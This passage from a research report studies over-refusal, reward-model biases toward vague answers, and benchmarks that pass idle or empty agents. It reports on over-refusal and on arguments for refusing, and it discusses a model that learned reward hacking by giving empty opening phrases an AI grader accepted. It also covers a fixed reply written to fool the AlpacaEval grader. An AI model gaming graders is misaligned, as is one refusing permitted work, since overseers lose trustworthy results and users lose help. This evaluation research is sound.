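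The researchers also tested 620 prompts related to biological risks. In the controlled comparison, safety was the same and helpfulness rose by about half a point. GPT-5 was safer than o3, and 14.7% of its unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 is also more capable, so the safety training may not account for the whole difference.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in research from bare refusals toward explanations and safer alternatives. Several other repairs follow the same idea:

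- Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the example refusals used in training into a stock phrase and a reason. Training on the reasons alone reduced needless refusals and kept safety at a comparable level. The stock phrases had made models rely on superficial cues, such as the word "shoot" in a question about photography.
- The harmlessness scale in *Pragma-VL* (2026) runs from −2 to 2. A bare refusal gets 0, and one with an explanation gets 1 or 2.
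- *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) adds a separate reward for harmless requests, which averages a helpfulness score with a check for refusals.

### Which kinds of caution do reward models prefer?

Reward models favor some cautious answers and penalize others. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how they treat vague answers, using 100 questions, mostly about research on language technology. A language model wrote two versions of each answer, one with a few specific claims and one with many general claims. Four reward models chose the vague version far more often than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance.

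One possible reason is that the people who rated the training data may have penalized vague statements less because they are harder to prove wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained a reward model on extra pairs of answers in which the vague one was labelled worse, and did the same for four other biases, including length and flattery. The model's average disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

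Openly expressing doubt has the opposite effect. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), reward models became 22.6% less accurate on average when researchers added an expression of uncertainty to the correct answer. When an answer was wrong, they preferred the version without one. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses "hedging" to mean any preference for or against cautious language that doesn't depend on the answer's quality. If a reward model favours vague claims but penalises expressed doubt, training on it could produce vague claims in a confident tone.

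Reward models' scores for refusals depend on the request. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (*Let Them Down Easy!*, 2025) had six reward models score five ways of responding, from a flat refusal to a full answer. When the user had a malicious purpose, several ranked the flat refusal first. They often gave their lowest scores to partial answers, which give general information but nothing the user could act on. In a study with 480 people, partial answers were the most popular alternative to a full answer and drew less than half as much negative reaction as flat refusals.

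Developers can't simply adopt the users' preferences, though. The partial answers were deliberately vague and didn't tell users that anything was missing, so they were evasive too. Participants also liked full answers best even when playing someone with a malicious purpose.

Scores based on user satisfaction can reward invented answers over refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), users were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with made-up ones, and least satisfied with refusals. Explaining occasional refusals raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but users who received these explanations were still slightly less satisfied overall than users who never met a refusal.

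Refusals also drive some users away. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) compares nearly identical requests that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In 7 of the 13 cases with enough data, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued the conversation by 3 to 17 percentage points. A company that trained its models to keep users talking would therefore have a reason to make the models refuse less, whether or not the refusals were justified.

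### When refusing too often is the cheaper mistake

A high refusal rate can be a sensible choice. *Constitutional AI* acknowledges that evasiveness could be a virtue in some contexts, and Al Hasan and Biswas note that stricter models reduce harmful output in sensitive domains. If a model gets questions about dangerous pathogens, one harmful answer could do more damage than thousands of needless refusals.

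To set this trade-off deliberately, evaluators have to state how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer. If that number is k, the model should refuse when the chance that an answer would be harmful is above 1/(1 + k), by the same calculation as for fixed-risk weather warnings. With k = 99, this threshold is 1%.

A reward that doesn't state k still implies one. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward that its designers deliberately tilted toward refusal:

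| | Risky request | Harmless request | Ambiguous request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | 3 | −1.5 | 2 |
| Answer | −3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

If a request is either risky or harmless, refusing has the higher expected score when the chance of risk is above one-third, so k is 2. But if the request is labelled "ambiguous", refusing scores higher whatever the request contains. A revised version removes this incentive by giving −0.2 for refusing an ambiguous request and 0.5 for answering it.

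The best choice of model also depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose they make up 1% of requests, and models behave as they did on OR-Bench in Al Hasan and Biswas's tests. The table gives the total loss from 10,000 requests, measured in needless refusals. The last row assumes that every answer to a harmful request is harmful.

| | k = 100 | k = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 95 | 1,679 |
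| Falcon-3-7B | 938 | 938 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,131 | 4,101 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 2,997 | 297,126 |
| Airavata-7B | 5,199 | 121,029 |
| Refuses everything | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Answers everything | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

All five models are better than refusing everything when k is 100, but DeepSeek and Airavata are worse than refusing everything when k is 10,000. Falcon replaces Qwen as the best model when k passes about 5,400. This switch depends entirely on Qwen's harmful answers to 0.16% of harmful requests, and measuring such a low rate reliably takes thousands of test questions.

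## Fixed replies and idle agents that pass automated tests

In τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, the agent talks to a simulated airline or retail customer. It can search the company's database and change bookings or orders, but it has to follow the company's rules. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should then check the ticket and refuse.

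### When the right outcome is no change

τ-bench grades the result of the conversation, as Zhu, Jin and colleagues explain in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). A program compares the final database with the expected one and, for some tasks, also checks whether the agent's replies contain certain text, such as a number. The route the agent took doesn't affect the grade, which is sensible because many routes can lead to a correct booking.

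An agent passes the refund task if the database ends up exactly as it began, and the program doesn't check for any particular text. An agent that finds the ticket, reads the rules and explains the refusal passes, but so does one that stops immediately, because neither changes the database.

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks.

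An idle agent looks even better on the reliability measure pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent passes in all of k attempts. If an agent has an 80% chance of passing each task and its attempts are independent, it passes all five of five attempts on only 33% of tasks. The idle agent does the same thing every time, so it scores 38% for any k.

An agent that prints the whole database does slightly better, with 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks. It passes a few extra tasks because the program checks its reply only for the right text. This is like always forecasting a tornado when the score doesn't count false alarms.

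Subtracting 38 points from every agent's airline score wouldn't fix it, because a competent agent also leaves the database alone when it should. Suppose that 38 of 100 tasks call for no change, and compare the idle agent with two invented ones:

| | Correct changes (62 tasks) | Correctly left alone (38 tasks) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idle agent | 0 | 38 | 38 |
| Eager agent | 33 | 2 | 35 |
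| Careful agent | 25 | 35 | 60 |

The eager agent completes more than half of the tasks that require a change, yet it ranks below the idle agent. An airline might agree with that ranking, because the eager agent also makes changes in 36 cases where it should make none. Readers can't see this from the total, but they could if the two columns were reported separately, and they would also see that the idle agent never completes a change.

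Another possible repair is to check the reply as well as the database, but this works only if the reply must contain something the agent could not know without looking it up. If any refusal were enough, an agent could pass all 38 tasks by telling every customer "I'm sorry, I can't do that", just as a model that refuses everything passes a test made up of harmful requests.

### A program that always outputs zero

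KernelBench has agents write fast programs for graphics processors. It runs each program on random inputs and compares the output with that of a reference program. Zhu and colleagues found that in some tasks the random inputs barely test the program. One of these tasks involves a function that subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with 0. If all the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the right output is always 0, so a program that ignores its input and outputs zeros would pass.

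Another function turns a list of n numbers into shares that add up to 1, then takes their average, which is 1/n whatever the numbers are. These tasks resemble forecasting clear skies for the Sahara in the dry season, where the constant answer is correct. The fix is to choose inputs that change the output. The examples show what the test would accept, not that agents submitted constant programs.

### Two-thirds of the marks for an empty file

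A scoring program can also give credit for the wrong thing. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examine their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. Its tasks require an agent to download many pages of trade records, remove duplicates and submit the cleaned records with a summary and a log of what it did.

The original scoring program awarded 100 points across six areas but never compared the submitted records with the true ones. For the 30 points labeled "correctness", it compared the number of records in the file with the number the agent claimed to have submitted. These numbers match if an agent submits an empty file and reports zero records.

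Zhang and colleagues ran three prepared submissions through the program. The last column shows a score that does use the true records:

| Submission | Original score | Score against the true records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The correct records | 0.987 | 1 |
| Invented records in the right format | 0.987 | 0 |
| No records, with a tidy summary and log | 0.648 | 0 |

Real models also submitted empty files. In one task, GPT-4o failed to get any data in 16 of 30 runs because it kept repeating the same faulty request. Each time, it submitted a correctly formatted file with no records and honestly logged that it could not fetch the data. It did not try to exploit the scoring. In another test, all five of Llama 3.3 70B's submissions scored zero against the true records but averaged 0.523 on the original score.

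Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a faulty scoring method can produce a misleading result even when the agent isn't behaving strategically. Searching the agents' logs for cheating would therefore miss cases like these.

The repaired score is the F1 score. If a is the number of true records submitted, b the number of wrong or duplicate ones, and c the number missing, it is

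F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

An empty file has a = 0 and scores 0. The formula leaves out correct negatives, as Gilbert did in 1884, and it always ranks submissions in the same order as his ratio of verification, a/(a + b + c). The comparison with Gilbert is this report's, not the ComtradeBench paper's.

The repair requires a complete list of the true records. ComtradeBench has one because it generates its own data, but benchmarks that send agents to live websites usually don't.

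### The checklist of 2025

Zhu and colleagues turned these and other faults into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It covers whether a task really requires the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure, whether a passing grade means that the agent did the task, and what the builders report. Several items deal with empty or uninformative answers:

- The correct answer is too complex to guess.
- An agent can't pass by listing every possible answer.
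- Trivial changes to a database or website are unlikely to produce the correct final state.
- If a language model does the grading, there is evidence that it is accurate, consistent and in agreement with people.
- The builders publish the results of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing.

The last item is a null baseline, the score that a benchmark gives to an empty, constant or random submission. It is among the easiest checks on the list to run, since an agent that does nothing doesn't need a model. It also doesn't require a theory about what might be wrong. Someone who had never thought about forbidden refunds would still have seen the 38% score and looked for the reason.

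Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their grading, and all ten left out information they should have reported. Only GAIA, a test of general assistants, met the item on trivial agents, by reporting results for a search engine.

### What changed in 2026

Zhang and colleagues also tested τ-bench's scoring program on recorded conversations. A successful conversation scored 1, but the score fell to 0 when they altered one database entry or put a wrong answer in the reply. The program distinguished right work from wrong work in these tests, yet an empty run still passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks (4.3%).

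The 6% found in 2025 would be about seven tasks, so there may have been a small improvement, or the two teams may have used slightly different versions. The recheck didn't include the airline tasks, where the problem had been much larger.

Other benchmarks do reject empty work. The same team tested the scorer of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether a model calls software functions correctly. The scorer rejected calls with the details left blank in all 400 cases.

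*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) simulates 35 online services, including email, calendars and payment systems, and gives agents errands that involve several of them. The paper includes a null baseline, an agent that gave one fixed, uninformative reply and used no tools. It passed 0 of 397 tasks.

The design of the tasks helps explain the zero. Every reference solution uses at least three different tools in at least two services. An attempt must also pass every check that applies to the task:

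1. A program tests whether the final state of the services has the required properties.
2. An AI grader compares the agent's changes with those in the reference solution.
3. If the task has a reference reply, an AI grader compares the agent's closing message with it.
4. If the task comes with special instructions, an AI grader checks whether the agent followed them.

The third check covers requests for information, where the correct result may again be an unchanged database. In τ-bench, such a task could leave the grader with nothing to check.

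Yang and colleagues then applied the 2025 checklist to MultiVerse and five similar benchmarks. Only MultiVerse reported results for a trivial agent, so the practice is still far from standard.

When an agent that does nothing scores zero, this shows only that doing nothing fails the tests, not that other strategies without real work would fail too. Some MultiVerse tasks depend on information that only the user has, such as how many croissants a customer ordered. In 29.5% of attempts at these tasks, real models finished without consulting the user. About 4.7% of those attempts passed, usually because a default choice happened to be right or the data in the services suggested the answer. A baseline agent that always assumes the default might reveal this problem, which an agent that does nothing can't.

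### Testing both ends of the scale

Terminal-Bench 3 is a set of difficult command-line tasks for AI agents. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) studies the records of the benchmark's construction, which cover 639 scored tasks. The records include 1,309 runs with an empty solution and 1,605 with the task author's own solution.

The empty solution should fail and the author's solution should pass. These two controls resemble the 0 and 1 of a skill score. If either gives the wrong result, the scores in between are hard to interpret.

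The study doesn't report how many of the empty solutions passed. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also caution that when an empty solution fails, this rules out only the simplest fault in the grader, which might still accept some other worthless submission.

The author's solution tests for the opposite fault, a grader that rejects everything. No agent had honestly solved 125 of the tasks, which would normally suggest that they were very hard. The records gave a more mixed picture:

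| What the evidence showed | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| The author's own solution failed | 14 |
| Technical breakdowns caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| Agents could pass only by getting around the grader | 4 |
| Too little evidence to tell | 21 |
| The author's solution passed and none of these faults appeared | 78 |

In one task, all 18 ordinary attempts ended in technical failure before the agent had done any real work. The task's pass rate was 0%, the same as if the agent had worked at length and failed.

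The 78 remaining tasks are the most likely to be really difficult, but the evidence for 53 of them is weak because the author's solution had run only once. The researchers suggest that benchmark builders publish the results of both controls for their hardest tasks.

### Graders that are language models

Benchmark builders often use a language model to grade answers that a program can't easily judge, but the model can misread an empty answer.

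WebArena, which tests how well agents use websites, includes some impossible tasks whose expected answer is "N/A". Zhu and colleagues found that the AI grader accepted an empty reply to these tasks. The grader could also miss plain errors. One question asked how long it would take to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The expected answer was 63 minutes. The agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the grader marked it correct.

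AlpacaEval 2.0 uses an AI grader to choose between a model's answer and a reference model's. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports a win rate of 86.5% for one fixed reply written to confuse the grader, while fixed replies that were only persuasive stayed below 1%.

That reply took deliberate effort, but a model can also learn to give empty replies during training without anyone intending it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a language model set the reward by comparing each answer with a reference answer. The model being trained stopped solving the problems and wrote only phrases that usually open a solution, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the grader accepted.

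A simple calculation shows how this can happen even with a good grader. Suppose the grader accepts a share H of right answers and a share F of ordinary wrong ones. If the model has a chance q of solving a problem, an honest attempt earns on average

F + (H − F) × q

With H = 0.95, F = 0.05 and q = 0.3, trying to solve the problem scores 0.32 on average. An empty opening phrase scores higher if the grader accepts it more than 32% of the time. On problems that the model solves only 10% of the time, the grader needs to accept the phrase just over 14% of the time.

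A model can also easily learn to reply with only this phrase, because nearly every worked solution begins with a similar one and the model just has to stop after it.

The grader in this example has an excellent Peirce score of 0.9, so a developer choosing graders by balanced accuracy would have been happy with it. But if the developer's test set contained only full-length answers, the score doesn't measure how the grader treats an opening phrase with nothing after it.

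Zhao and colleagues fixed the fault by training a new grader on additional examples, which were the first sentences of answers, labeled as wrong. The new grader almost never accepted such openings. This is strong evidence that the fix works for empty openings, but weaker evidence that it works for other kinds of worthless reply that the added examples didn't include.

### How often newer graders are wrong

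MultiVerse provides more recent evidence from experiments in August and September 2026. Its AI graders, versions of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged each result three times and took the majority verdict. The fixed reply's score of 0 out of 397 is encouraging, but it combines all the checks. A program also tested the final state of the services, so the score doesn't show what the AI graders would have accepted by themselves.

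Human reviewers checked the AI graders' decisions on 200 attempts by real models. The last column gives the Peirce score that follows from their counts:

| What the grader judged | Wrong results accepted | Right results rejected | Peirce score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes to the services | 5 of 86 | 0 of 114 | 0.94 |
| Closing message | 6 of 38 | 2 of 62 | 0.81 |
| Special instructions | 0 of 47 | 0 of 53 | 1 |

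The closing-message grader accepted about one in six incorrect messages. Some of these errors arose because it was given only the message and not the agent's actions, so it couldn't check whether the agent had done what it claimed. A more capable model would have had the same problem. Taking the majority of three judgments didn't improve agreement with the reviewers, probably because all three were usually wrong in the same way.

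Correcting all 13 errors would have changed 8 of the 200 outcomes and lowered the overall success rate from 44% to 42%. Most of the remaining errors made no difference because the attempt failed another check anyway. Overlapping checks therefore gave some protection, while using one grader repeatedly gave none in this sample. However, overlapping checks also create more work for task writers and more ways for a correct attempt to fail.

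### A faulty formula or a faulty grader

Percent correct ranks "never a tornado" above Finley's forecasts even if every tornado report is accurate and every sum is right, so the fault lies in the formula. In the 2025 training run, maximizing the share of correct answers was reasonable, but the grader wrongly counted empty phrases as correct.

One way to tell the two faults apart is to imagine a grader that applies the written rule without ever making a mistake, and to see whether the empty answer would still pass:

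| Case | What the rule rewards | Would a perfect grader pass the empty or constant answer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| τ-bench, forbidden requests | An unchanged database | Yes |
| KernelBench, some tasks | The right output on the chosen inputs | Yes |
| ComtradeBench, original score | A well-formed and consistent report | Partly, with 0.648 out of 1 |
| WebArena, impossible tasks | Recognizing that the task is impossible | No |
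| The 2025 training run | An answer that matches the reference | No |

In the first three cases, a more capable grader would not help, so the builders have to change the rule or the tasks. In the last two, the rule can stay, but someone has to replace or retrain the grader.

Weather researchers also have to work with wrong counts. Finley's observers missed some tornadoes. If they missed 20 that he had not forecast, moving those cases from correct negatives to misses would lower his Peirce score from 0.523 to 0.368. But a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would score 0 whatever the observers recorded.

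The Peirce score protects against empty forecasts in this way because a forecast can't affect the observations. An observer would miss a tornado on a remote farm whether or not Finley had called the district favorable. But an AI grader reads the answer it marks, so the answer's wording can cause the grader to pass it by mistake. No formula applied to the grader's verdicts can correct this in general. One could subtract the points that a particular phrase earns, but only after discovering the phrase, and there may be others.

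The faults also differ in how people can find them. Gilbert needed only Finley's published counts to show what was wrong with percent correct, and the proof will always hold. Someone has to run an AI grader to learn whether it accepts an empty reply, and the result applies only to that grader with those instructions. The result can also become outdated when the models being graded change. Human reviewers checked MultiVerse's graders on ten of its twelve models, because they had finished before the two newest, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were added to the test.
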